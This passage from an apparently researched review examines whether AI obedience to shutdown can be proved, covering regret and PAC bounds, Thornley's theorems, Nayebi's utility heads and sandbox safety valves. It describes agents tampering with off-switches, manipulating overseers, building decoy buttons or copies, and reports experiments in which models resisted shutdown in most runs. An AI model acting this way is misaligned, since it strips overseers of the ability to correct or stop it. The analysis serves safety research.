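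This is why Byrnes says alignment isn't a performance measure. He pictures the AI's model of the world with some things marked as good and others as bad. The AI is aligned if the marks match what people want it to try to do. Its performance depends on its outputs, which the marks help cause, but a mark may not have affected any output yet. Byrnes wants to visit Paris and never has, so you couldn't tell that he wants to from a record of his travels. Similarly, trainers might punish an AI whenever they catch it misleading them. It could learn to avoid misleading people or merely to avoid getting caught, and if the trainers caught it every time, it would behave the same either way.

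However, a regret bound also limits what the AI will do in the future, which a record of past behaviour does not. If a bad mark would one day lead the AI to tamper, and tampering would add more regret than the bound allows, the theorem rules it out. Kosoy can therefore accept that alignment and performance are different and still say that performance is all she needs, which is how Byrnes reads her. He replies that if a class of learners has an inner alignment problem, nobody will be able to prove a regret bound for it without dealing with that problem directly.

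Kosoy disputes Byrnes's claim that inner misalignment cannot arise in simple Bayesian learners. In her theory, it takes the form of harmful hypotheses in the prior, the probabilities that the learner starts with. A hypothesis can describe an agent with harmful aims, and an AI that comes to believe it may act disastrously. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says this could happen if the AI's starting beliefs are too different from the user's. Her theory therefore has to deal with the danger explicitly, which brings her closer to Byrnes than the indirect argument suggests. But she treats the danger as a fact about probabilities, so she can hope to handle it with the usual mathematics.

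### How far apart they are

Byrnes concluded in 2021 that he and Kosoy differed mainly in the kind of learner they had in mind. He thought she was studying algorithms that update probabilities on a list of hypotheses, or more elaborate versions of them. She replied that she was studying a class of requirements, which any algorithm might meet. Q-learning, for example, satisfies the sort of bound she wants, even though it estimates how good each action is in each state instead of keeping a list of hypotheses.

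Kosoy goes further and claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must do nearly as well as possible, on average over the environments in some natural prior, when it gives enough weight to the distant future. She includes algorithms that use deep neural networks, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior for them or how quickly their regret shrinks. If she is right, an AI that was good at RL-on-thoughts would satisfy some regret bound too. But a bound with an unknown prior and rate can't show that a particular AI will leave its off-switch alone. Someone would first have to work out both, and Byrnes expects them to run into inner misalignment when they try.

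Byrnes's argument is also mainly about one kind of learner, future AI that works like the human brain and keeps learning as it runs. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he calls language models a profoundly different class of algorithm, whose abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation. So he won't take good behavior in language models as much evidence about the AI he has in mind. By the same reasoning, his argument applies less to an AI that learns its concepts mainly by imitating people.

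They agree that theorems are worth having. Byrnes would like to prove that an AI is aligned and stays aligned as it learns, which he considers very hard but not necessarily impossible. They also agree that a realistic AI can't count on having the true environment in its hypothesis class, and that its hypotheses should be able to predict some things without predicting others. The law of conservation of energy, for instance, doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, and physicists don't consider that a flaw.

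Kosoy makes an argument similar to Byrnes's in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. If researchers don't understand some aspect of intelligent agency, she writes, then an AI either lacks it and is probably too weak to protect humanity, or has it and is probably misaligned. Inventing concepts is a good candidate for such an aspect. But she and Byrnes disagree about the order of work. Kosoy expects a general theory of agents to come first and to make proofs about safety possible. Byrnes thinks that building a good enough prior, including useful concepts that no human has thought of, is almost as hard as the whole safety problem.

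In *My AGI safety research* for 2025, Byrnes wrote that he was still quite confused about concept extrapolation. He planned in 2026 to make progress on aligning brain-like AI, or on proving that it can't be done. Kosoy commented in January 2026, just after the piece was published, that his programme was potentially very useful, because a theory of agents has to be broad enough to include humans and brain science could help with that. She hoped, though, that his work would make more contact with the mathematics.

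## The view that obedience to shutdown should be proved on its own

Kosoy and Byrnes treat resistance to shutdown as one of many dangers that a good theory should cover. Other researchers start by defining what obeying the off-switch involves, then try to design an agent that provably obeys it, however well or badly it does everything else.

Nate Soares and colleagues set out what they wanted from such an agent in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper from 2015. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases their criteria:

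1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The original list, as the philosopher David Thorstad gives it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also includes the requirements that the agent not deceive its programmers and that it tend to repair safety measures that break.

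It is hard to stop an agent from blocking its shutdown button without giving it a reason to press the button. Suppose an agent expects 70 units of reward if it keeps running and none if it shuts down, so it has a reason to block the button. If its programmers offer it 80 units for shutting down, it has a reason to press the button itself. Only a shutdown reward of exactly 70 units removes both incentives, and the required amount changes whenever the reward the agent expects from running changes. Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction to the agent's goal that automatically keeps the two rewards equal. But Thornley (2024) reports in *The shutdown problem* that Soares and colleagues found several ways in which such agents are still not safe to shut down.

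### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also learn from experience to avoid its off-switch. A cleaning robot might earn 7 units of reward for cleaning the hall and 10 for cleaning the kitchen. Half the time, an operator stops it when it gets to the kitchen, and it earns nothing. If the robot concludes that the kitchen is worth only 5 on average, it will stay in the hall, where nobody interrupts it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change which behavior it learns is optimal.

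Whether a learner has this property can depend on a small detail. Q-learning estimates the value of going to the kitchen from the best action available there, even if the operator didn't let the robot take it, so it arrives at 10. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the action the robot took, so it arrives at 5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa becomes so with a simple change. They also showed how to make an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment safely interruptible.

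In this case good performance and obedience go together, because the benchmark is the best policy for a world without interruptions. But the result only covers an operator who overrides the agent's actions. Nayebi points out that it doesn't ensure that the agent is honest or that any agents it builds will be obedient. The result is also mainly about training. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that the treatment of interventions matters while an agent is learning, but that the policy it ended up with is what matters once it is in use.

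### Three theorems about useful agents

Thornley considers agents that have finished training. As in the 2015 criteria, the agent should obey the button, leave it alone and otherwise be useful. Thornley proves three theorems, each showing that some innocent-looking conditions lead agents towards manipulating the button.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Suppose these options make the chance of a press 50%, 10% and 90%. Under the theorem's conditions, an agent that even slightly prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers to shut down will reliably try to cause one. The conditions include that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers better odds of an outcome it prefers, and has no objection to manipulating the button in itself.

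The second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. To be useful, it should prefer finding five facts to finding four, at least when it runs for the same time in both cases. Suppose it can find anywhere from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one. That makes 36 pairs of one short run and one long run, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, adding a fact to either side makes it prefer that side. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that of any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

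According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate the button. For example, a reasonably patient fact-finder would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, so it would give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. Making the agent impatient would reduce the danger but also make it less useful, since most worthwhile tasks involve giving up something now for a larger gain later.

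Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm does nearly as well as possible if the agent gives enough weight to the distant future. Such patient agents would also give up the most to control the off-switch, unless their objective counts tampering as a large enough loss.

Thornley gives two reasons why training an agent to dislike tampering wouldn't provide real assurance. First, the agent might learn to avoid only the methods that trainers thought to penalize. If they penalized it for blocking access to a button, it could still build a decoy button, make threats, or create copies of itself that ignore the button. Second, the aversion might be too weak, so that it holds throughout training but gives way when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity. In the terms of the indirect argument, nobody would know whether the agent always loses at least c by tampering.

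### Agents that ignore how long they will run

Since then, Thornley has developed a proposal to give up complete preferences. Trainers would try to produce an agent that has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens to the agent up to its shutdown. The agent might prefer five facts to four whether the run is short or long, but no number of extra facts would make it prefer a long run to a short one. This lack of preference differs from indifference, which a small bonus to one option can turn into a preference. For example, someone who can't choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician may still be unable to choose after a small rise in doctors' pay.

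In practice, an agent without a preference picks at random, so it might resist shutdown half the time if it knew how long each option would let it run. In the real world, it is never certain when someone will shut it down, so each option could lead to a short run or a long one. Suppose that if it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of a short run with one fact and a 10% chance of a long run with three. Resisting takes effort that leaves it with one fewer fact in a run of either length, but it reverses the odds, giving a 10% chance of a short run with no facts and a 90% chance of a long run with two.

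An ordinary agent resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 facts by resisting and only 1.2 by allowing it. The proposed agent compares only runs of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives it one fact instead of none in a short run, and three instead of two in a long run, so it allows shutdown. More generally, such an agent never gives up anything to change how long it is likely to run. It acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown comes.

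That makes the agent reckless in other ways. It might steal two dollars for its user instead of earning one, even if the theft makes immediate shutdown almost certain and costs the user a hundred dollars of later earnings. The proposed remedy is to shut the agent down and retrain it, which is possible because it doesn't resist. The agent might also block the shutdown button by accident, for example by building a factory on top of it.

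The proofs show that an agent with the right preferences will behave this way, but not that training produces those preferences. The suggested method gives an agent less reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length, and stops it from remembering which lengths it chose before. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used this method on agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents chose almost evenly between the available lengths and collected nearly as many coins as possible for the length they chose.

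### Five goals in order of priority

Nayebi starts with an impossibility result. Suppose an agent earns nothing after shutdown and can tamper with its reward signal to receive more than twice the best genuine reward forever. If it maximizes its total reward, it will tamper. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can satisfy all five criteria in every environment of this kind.

Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five separate scores, called utility heads. In order of priority, they are:

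1. *Deference.* The agent gets +1 for waiting for a human's approval and −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down.
2. *Switch access.* It loses points if it changes the probability that the off-switch works.
3. *Truthfulness.* It gets +1 if all its messages are true and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact.* It loses up to 1 point for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals, which discourages irreversible actions.
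5. *The task.* It gets between −B and B for useful work.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that success on the task can't make up for disobedience. If B = 1 and the weights are 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1, an agent that acts without approval loses 16 points on deference. It can gain back at most 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for low impact and 2 for the task, so it ends up at least 3 points worse off. This difference is the safety margin for deference, Δ₁. Lying and needless impact have their own margins, Δ₂ and Δ₃.

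The one-round theorem covers a version of the off-switch game in which neither the agent nor the human sees everything. The agent can disable the switch and act, wait for the human to approve or refuse, or shut itself down. Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids needless impact. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. The result holds whatever each side knows, and even if the human is not fully rational.

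The result depends partly on how the game is set up, though, because the only way to disable the switch is a move that the deference score directly penalizes. Outside the game, somebody has to decide which of an agent's many possible actions count as disabling the switch. Nayebi also shows that obedience doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the human approves everything, an obedient agent takes the action.

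The theorem also has an approximate version for agents that learn their scores. Let the learning error be the most by which the learned total can differ from the true one, and the planning error the amount by which the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible. Then

Pr(violation) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × learning error).

With the weights above and the full penalty of 1 for any needless impact, the margins are 3, 3 and 1. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of a violation is at most about 8.3%.

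The planning error is the same thing as regret, and the proof works the same way as the indirect argument, so Nayebi's approach is closer to Kosoy's than it looks. The main difference is that Nayebi designs the score so that disobedience is sure to lower it, while Kosoy wants the agent to learn much of the score from the user. Nayebi's approach gets around the impossibility result because of what the five scores measure and because it assumes the agent can't rewrite them. Having five scores isn't the reason, since their weighted sum is still a single number.

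### From one round to many

The many-round theorem covers agents that act repeatedly and build other agents, which inherit the five scores. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor of γ per round. For T rounds, the bound is

Pr(any violation) ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × learning error/(1 − γ)) × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

where C depends on the safety margins. The last factor is there because late violations hardly affect the discounted total. If γ is 1/3, a violation in the tenth round counts for about 1/20,000 as much as one in the first, so even a tiny shortfall could hide it. Over ten rounds, the last factor is 29,524. If C is 1, limiting the chance of a violation to 1% requires a combined error of about one in three million. Over twenty rounds, the factor is about 1.7 billion.

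A larger γ would slow this growth, but the theorem requires γ to be small. Breaking a rule now might bring rewards later, so each safety margin has to be larger than anything the agent could gain in later rounds. According to Nayebi's appendix, adjusting the weights can achieve this only if γ is below 1/3 at best. In fact γ has to be below 1/9, because the low-impact margin is at most the weight on low impact, and the first four weights add up to more than four times that weight. For higher values, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, which means capping their size. But a cap that applies equally to every round also shrinks the safety margin, so it is hard to see how this helps. As it stands, the theorem covers agents that hardly look ahead, and by Thornley's reasoning such agents are not much use.

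Nayebi also gives a bound on the gradual loss of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is very weak, since it allows a 96% chance that the measure rises above 0.9 even if the agent breaks no rules for ten rounds.

A more general problem is that the theorems need the learned scores to be accurate for every possible history, but Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average. A PAC guarantee doesn't ensure accuracy for every history, because it allows some mistakes and covers only cases like those in training. Suppose a learned truthfulness score is wrong in only one conversation out of a million, where it rates a lie as true. Its average error is tiny, but an agent that looks for high scores may seek out that conversation.

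Nayebi treats getting accurate scores as an ordinary machine learning problem that requires enough data and thorough testing. For instance, developers could measure truthfulness with a fact-checking system. Nayebi acknowledges that some of these measures work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) but would need richer data for agents that use tools for hours. Byrnes would probably be less optimistic, since he thinks an agent's concepts of honesty and manipulation may shift as it learns. A direct proof of obedience therefore still raises the question of what learning theory can guarantee.

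### What a program can check

Nayebi also considers what happens if someone hacks an agent and replaces its scores. No program can determine, for every such agent, whether it will ever misbehave just by inspecting it. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that runs it, does nothing in the meantime, and tampers with its off-switch if the program finishes. A perfect safety checker could then tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

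However, people can prove that many particular programs will finish. Similarly, the result leaves open whether someone could design an agent along with a proof that it is safe.

A checker can do more if it looks only a limited number of steps ahead. It can run the agent repeatedly in simulation and count the violations. Nayebi shows that this takes a manageable amount of time and need not reveal the agent's inner workings. But Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation within the limit, while the proposed test passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below a quarter, so it could pass an agent that tampers in one run out of ten. More runs would improve the estimate, but no number of clean runs can show that the chance is zero. The result also depends on how accurate the simulation is.

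### Shutdown as the highest priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, go further than Nayebi by making obedience to a shutdown instruction infinitely more important than the task, so that no amount of coffee could make up for one act of disobedience. "Non-Archimedean" refers to scales on which no number of small gains adds up to a large one. This would solve Thornley's problem of an aversion that is too weak, but the agent would still have to recognize every kind of disobedience. It could also become useless in a different way, because the smallest reduction in the risk of disobeying would matter more than the whole task.

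The priority also has to depend on what the person wants at the time, because an instruction to shut down and an instruction to keep running require opposite behaviour. Benavoli and colleagues say this idea is simple but hard to learn from data about people's preferences. In their work the human has incomplete preferences, whereas in Thornley's the agent does. If developers make someone choose between two answers that she can't compare, she may choose differently on different days. She then looks irrational to the agent, which can give it less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't compare the options.

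Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would give the agent the goal of shutting itself down. Martin and colleagues described such an agent in 2016, and Goldstein and Robinson later developed the idea. The agent may switch itself off before it has done any work, so in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer makes the button hard to reach. He puts the agent in a weak sandbox inside a much stronger one, with the button between them. An agent that can't get out of the weak sandbox does useful work as its second-best option, while one that becomes dangerously capable gets out and switches itself off.

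It is difficult to ensure that an agent with any dangerous ability can also open the weak sandbox. Developers worried about unrestricted internet access could set up a web page that shuts the agent down as soon as anyone visits it. If they are worried about manipulation, they could provide puzzles that require working out what people are thinking but are easier than manipulating someone.

Conitzer sketches a proof that developers would never create a dangerous AI this way. It assumes that for every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to reach the button, and that developers will test an AI between the two levels. It also assumes that this AI will press the button immediately and that the developers will then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and doubts the last one in particular, because developers might strengthen the inner sandbox and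 try again. People might also come to depend on an AI that later reaches the button. Unlike an ordinary off-switch, though, the method doesn't rely on people to notice that an AI has become dangerous.

### Whether the problem is real, and what solutions cost

Thorstad doubts that the shutdown problem is as well supported as much of this work assumes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* addresses the fairly narrow question of whether there is good reason to think it is hard to build a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

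Thorstad's main reply to Thornley is that a request to shut down gives an agent new reasons to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting off the street, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent might also prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also care about the request itself. Thornley argues that it will be hard to build agents that always do what people want, but Thorstad thinks that sometimes failing to do so is very different from ignoring an urgent warning and causing a catastrophe.

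*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, 2023) gives another argument for expecting agents to resist shutdown. It considers an agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can either shut down or move to a state it can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, swapping the rewards of these two states turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. If training makes both goals equally likely, the agent has at most an even chance of choosing shutdown, and the chance is smaller when there are more such states. Thorstad objects to the assumption that the two goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave a stranger's albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one, and modern AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases.

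How often models resist shutdown in experiments also depends on their instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that in the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when nothing told them to allow it. A user instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. But Benavoli and colleagues point out that most models resisted more when the same kind of instruction was in the system prompt rather than the user's message, even though the system prompt should normally take precedence. It is hard to base a guarantee on behaviour that depends on where the instruction appears.

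Thorstad's criticisms work better against predictions of catastrophe than against the search for proofs. Even if nobody has shown that capable agents will resist shutdown, that doesn't prove they won't. A proof based on Thorstad's reply would have to show that the agent cares about people's wishes and understands the request correctly, and both are hard to guarantee for a learning agent.

Thorstad also argues that solutions can carry a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. In one of the grid worlds, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while an agent trained to be neutral about the run's length presses it only some of the time and often collects just one. The neutral agent would still choose at random if the longer run offered a thousand coins, so there is no limit to how large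 the loss could be.

Outside the grid world, the loss may be smaller. An agent that ignores its influence on when it shuts down can still make long-term investments, such as passing up one dollar today to earn three tomorrow, if shutdown before then is unlikely. It can also take care not to get hit by a car, because only a shutdown signal counts as the end of a run. It won't give anything up to delay that signal, even when its owner would be glad to have it running for longer, though the owner can still decide to leave it on.

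## What a regret or PAC bound says about a single act

The indirect argument works only if the regret bound is smaller than the reward the agent would lose by tampering. We can calculate how large that loss would have to be from the kinds of bounds that learning theorists can prove. We assume for now that the reward function penalizes tampering, although a badly chosen one might not.

### From total regret to one act

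Regret measures an agent's total loss over its lifetime, so the first step is to divide it among the agent's actions. The gap of an action is the expected reward the agent loses by taking it instead of the best action, assuming it acts optimally afterwards. Suppose an agent can earn 1 unit on each of ten steps. On step 4 it does nothing and earns nothing, so the gap is 1. On step 7 it breaks a tool, which halves its reward for that step and the remaining three, so the gap is 2. Its gaps on steps 8 to 10 are zero because it does the best it can with the broken tool. The gaps add up to 3, which is the difference between the 10 units it could have earned and the 7 it did earn.

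The same is true in general. Let V(h) be the most reward that the agent can expect from then on after a history h. Write hₜ for the history before step t and rₜ for the reward on that step. Then

V(h₁) − (r₁ + … + r_T) = [V(h₁) − r₁ − V(h₂)] + [V(h₂) − r₂ − V(h₃)] + … + [V(h_T) − r_T],

because every V after the first appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. The average of the left side is the regret. On the right, each bracket compares what the agent could expect before it acted with what it gets on that step and can expect afterwards, so its average is the gap of the action. Regret is therefore the expected sum of the gaps. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general version, the performance-difference lemma, which compares any two policies and discounts later rewards.

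No gap is negative, since no action is better than the best one. Suppose that whenever the agent tampers, the gaps over its lifetime add up to at least Δ. Then the expected sum is at least Δ times the chance of tampering, even if the agent makes no other mistakes. If R is a bound on regret, it follows that

Pr(tampering) ≤ R/Δ.

For example, if R is 50 and tampering always costs at least 1,000 units, the chance of tampering is at most 5%.

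### How much tampering would have to cost

Many regret bounds grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. For example, R might be 10√T, with a reward between 0 and 1 on each step, so the total reward is at most T. To limit the chance of tampering to 1%, Δ has to be at least a hundred times R.

| Steps (T) | Regret bound (R) | Δ needed for a 1% limit | Share of the highest possible reward |
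|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 million | all of it |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 10 million | a tenth |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 100 million | a hundredth |

At one step per second, these lifetimes are about 12 days, 3 years and 317 years. The 12-day agent would have to lose everything it could earn. The 3-year agent would have to lose a tenth, which it can't do if it waits until the last tenth of its life to tamper, because it has too little left to lose. The 1% limit can't cover such late tampering, however much damage it does.

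If each act of tampering loses the agent a fixed amount of reward, such as 1,000 units, the bound permits more acts over a longer life. It allows an average of 10 in a million steps and 1,000 in 10 billion, even though the rate falls from one step in 100,000 to one in 10 million. A single act may be enough to defeat an off-switch. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) makes a similar criticism using medicine as an example. A regret bound can't distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects if the total regret is the same.

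Part of this weakness comes from bounding the average regret, which leaves room for a small chance of very large regret. Foster and Rakhlin's bound for UCB instead limits the regret itself with probability at least 1 − δ. If tampering always pushed the regret above that limit, the agent would tamper with probability at most δ. For two slot machines and a million rounds, with the constant in the bound set to 1, the limit is about 6,200 units when δ is 1% and about 7,500 when δ is one in a million. If a similar bound held for an agent with an off-switch, it would keep the chance of tampering to one in a million as long as tampering always lost the agent a little under 1% of its lifetime reward.

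Some algorithms with low average regret behave less well. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) proved that when algorithms are tuned for the lowest possible expected regret on slot-machine problems, their regret has a very heavy tail, that of a truncated Cauchy distribution. Up to a cutoff, doubling a high level of regret only about halves the chance of exceeding it, just as doubling Δ halves R/Δ. More exploration makes extreme regret less likely. They also found that if the learner's assumptions are even slightly wrong, regret can grow much faster than the usual theory suggests.

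Even the better kind of bound grows with the agent's lifetime. For 100 million rounds, the 1% limit for two slot machines is about 69,000 units instead of 6,200. If an act loses the agent a fixed amount of reward, the bound will therefore eventually exceed that loss. The bound can exclude tampering over any long lifetime only if the loss from tampering keeps growing too, which could happen if the damage healed slowly enough. The clearest case is an act that loses the agent a fixed share of all its future reward. Such an act is a trap, and the usual proofs assume there are no traps, because a learner might discover one only by falling into it.

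*Low stakes alignment* explicitly makes a related assumption. It considers an AI that developers keep retraining, and it values each decision by what would follow if the AI behaved well from then on. Regret is then a sum of losses from single decisions, as in the calculation above. The goal is to keep regret to about ρk√T, where ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision, k is the delay before retraining takes effect, and T is the number of decisions. If ρ is 1, k is 100 and T is 100 million, the bound is 1 million units out of a possible 100 million. If a single decision could lose a million units, the bound would be a trillion, far more than everything at stake. The essay therefore assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their training or seize control of resources from humans. An AI that could avoid retraining by disabling its off-switch would violate that assumption.

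### Finding out by trying

An agent that doesn't know how tampering affects its reward may have to tamper to find out. Suppose one slot machine stands for leaving the switch alone and pays 1 unit 60% of the time, and another stands for disabling it and pays 1 unit 50% of the time. A learner can give up on the second machine without harm. But if that machine paid 70% of the time instead, a learner that gave up on it after unlucky early results would keep playing the worse machine. Using this kind of example, Dann and colleagues prove that a learner can guarantee sublinear expected regret in all such worlds only if it never stops trying both machines, though it can try the worse one less and less often.

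Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially rely on trying every possible behaviour. An agent wouldn't need to experiment with its off-switch if tampering were a bad idea under every hypothesis in its class. But then whoever chose the class would have had to rule out the danger beforehand, which is close to what Byrnes expects.

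A PAC bound instead limits the number of serious mistakes directly. In reinforcement learning, it usually limits how many episodes fall more than ε short of the best possible reward, where an episode is a run of fixed length after which everything resets. The agent may still fall short by ε/2 in every episode. Dann and colleagues therefore propose Uniform-PAC, a guarantee that covers every ε at once and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Under this guarantee, the number of episodes in which the agent's policy falls more than 1 unit short has a limit that doesn't rise with the agent's lifetime.

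The limit can still be very high. For the robot with twenty rooms and four possible moves, in episodes of ten moves, the bound Dann and colleagues prove for their algorithm allows about 16 million episodes with a loss of more than 1 unit each, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound also depends on the reset between episodes, which would repair any off-switch the robot had disabled.

### Harm that passes

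The difference between lasting and passing harm also came up in a discussion of Kosoy's early work. In 2017 she studied an agent that can let a mentor (she calls it an advisor) choose an action. The mentor may become corrupt, for instance if someone sabotages its channel to the agent or if the agent manipulates it. Such manipulation would count as tampering if the mentor also held the off-switch. Kosoy assumed that corruption was an "avoidable event", meaning roughly that some policy can avoid it for a long time and still get nearly the best possible reward.

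One reader objected that this condition is only meaningful for failures that do lasting damage. In the reader's example, a brick hits the agent in the face on round 2. The agent could have dodged but was certain not to. Over a long life, one brick makes almost no difference to the agent's performance, so its policy still approaches the optimum. If the policy only has to avoid the event for one round, the brick counts as avoidable even though this policy never avoids it.

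Kosoy's written definition excludes this example, because it requires the policy to avoid the event for much longer than the agent's planning horizon. But the objection still applies to her theorem, which guarantees that the share of reward the agent loses goes to zero as the horizon grows. If the agent loses five rounds' reward when the brick hits it, the loss is 0.5% over a thousand rounds and 0.0005% over a million. An agent can be hit every time and still meet the guarantee. Similarly, it could disable its off-switch for an hour, restore it, and still meet the guarantee.

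Another reader pointed out to Kosoy that a mentor who makes occasional mistakes might lead the agent into a trap. She replied that a trap takes away a share of the total reward that doesn't shrink as the horizon grows, so the agent can accept the risk only if its probability goes to zero. The probability of a harm whose share does shrink doesn't have to go to zero.

To protect the mentor, Kosoy in effect made corruption a trap. The mentor has to act as if the agent would do the worst possible thing from the moment the mentor became corrupt. She called this requirement much too strong in general, since by then the agent may have learned enough to manage without help. She later replaced the definition in *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* (delegative inverse reinforcement learning, her name for this setup). The new version assigns each action a number for how reluctant the mentor is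 to take it. Over any course of events, the total reluctance has to be at least about as large as the sum of the gaps. The mentor may behave arbitrarily once corrupt, provided that corrupting the mentor requires an action the mentor would never take. Nobody has to decide which events are avoidable any more, but the theorem still guarantees only that the share of reward lost shrinks toward zero, so temporary tampering that loses little reward remains possible.

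### Damage that the benchmark leaves out

So far, regret has meant how far the learner falls short of following the best policy from the beginning. Much of learning theory instead uses external regret, which compares the learner's actions with other actions on the history the learner produced. The two are the same for ordinary slot machines, because a machine's odds don't depend on what the player did before. They can differ when a person holds an off-switch, because the person reacts to what the agent does.

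*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an example in which the first action determines all later losses. We could apply the example to shutdown by supposing that an agent that disables its off-switch on round 1 loses 1 unit on every later round, whatever it does, and that an agent that leaves the switch alone never loses anything. An agent that disables the switch with probability 1/2 and then runs for another thousand rounds loses 500 units on average. But its external regret is zero, because on each round every other action would have led to the same loss after the same first move.

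Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead. Let fₜ be the loss on round t, which may depend on all the actions so far, and let X₁, X₂ and so on be the learner's actions. If the benchmark is a single action y, repeated on every round, the definitions are

external regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)],

policy regret = E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

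External regret is calculated by changing only the learner's current action and leaving its past actions as they were. Policy regret is calculated by changing the past actions too, so it is 500 in the example.

An algorithm can even keep its external regret low by increasing the losses of the alternatives. Suppose a certain action always causes the maximum loss on the next round, whatever the learner does then. A learner that keeps choosing this action incurs the maximum loss from the second round on, but so does every alternative on the same history. Arora and colleagues remark that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds that external regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts to the learner.

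Kosoy's definition avoids this problem because she compares the agent with the best policy followed from the start. The sum of the gaps avoids it too, because the gap of an action includes all the later reward the agent loses by taking it. But policy regret is harder to bound. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an environment that can react to all the learner's past actions.

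Policy regret can be bounded when losses depend only on the current action and the last m. The learner repeats each action for a block of rounds, so that the effects of earlier actions wear off, and then learns from the average loss in the block. This turns a regret bound that grows as √T into a policy regret bound that grows as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million rounds rises from 1,000 to 10,000. But in such an environment one act of tampering can add at most m + 1 units of loss, and the new bound is never smaller than that. R/Δ is therefore at least 1, so it places no limit on the chance of a single act.

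### Rare chances to tamper

A PAC guarantee limits how often a learned rule errs across all situations, so it may allow the rule to err every time in a rare kind of situation. Suppose a rule decides which actions an agent may take, and one situation in 100,000 offers a chance to tamper with the off-switch. If ε, the error rate the guarantee allows, is 1 in 100,000 or more, the rule can be wrong in every one of those situations and still meet the guarantee. Random testing might not reveal this, because a sample of 10,000 situations has about a 90% chance of including no opportunity to tamper.

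Suppose the class contains 2^1000 rules, the number that a thousand yes-or-no choices can describe, so that ln|H| is about 693. With δ = 0.01, the earlier formula (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε gives about 700,000 examples for an error rate of 1 in 1,000. That error rate is a hundred times the share of situations in which the agent could tamper. On average, only seven of the 700,000 examples would include an opportunity to tamper.

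Limiting failure to 1% of the chances to tamper requires an ε of 1 in 10 million, for which the formula gives about 7 billion examples. That many is always enough, but the learner might succeed with fewer. Even with this guarantee, an agent that meets 10 million situations will have about a hundred chances to tamper, and at a 1% error rate it will take one of them on average.

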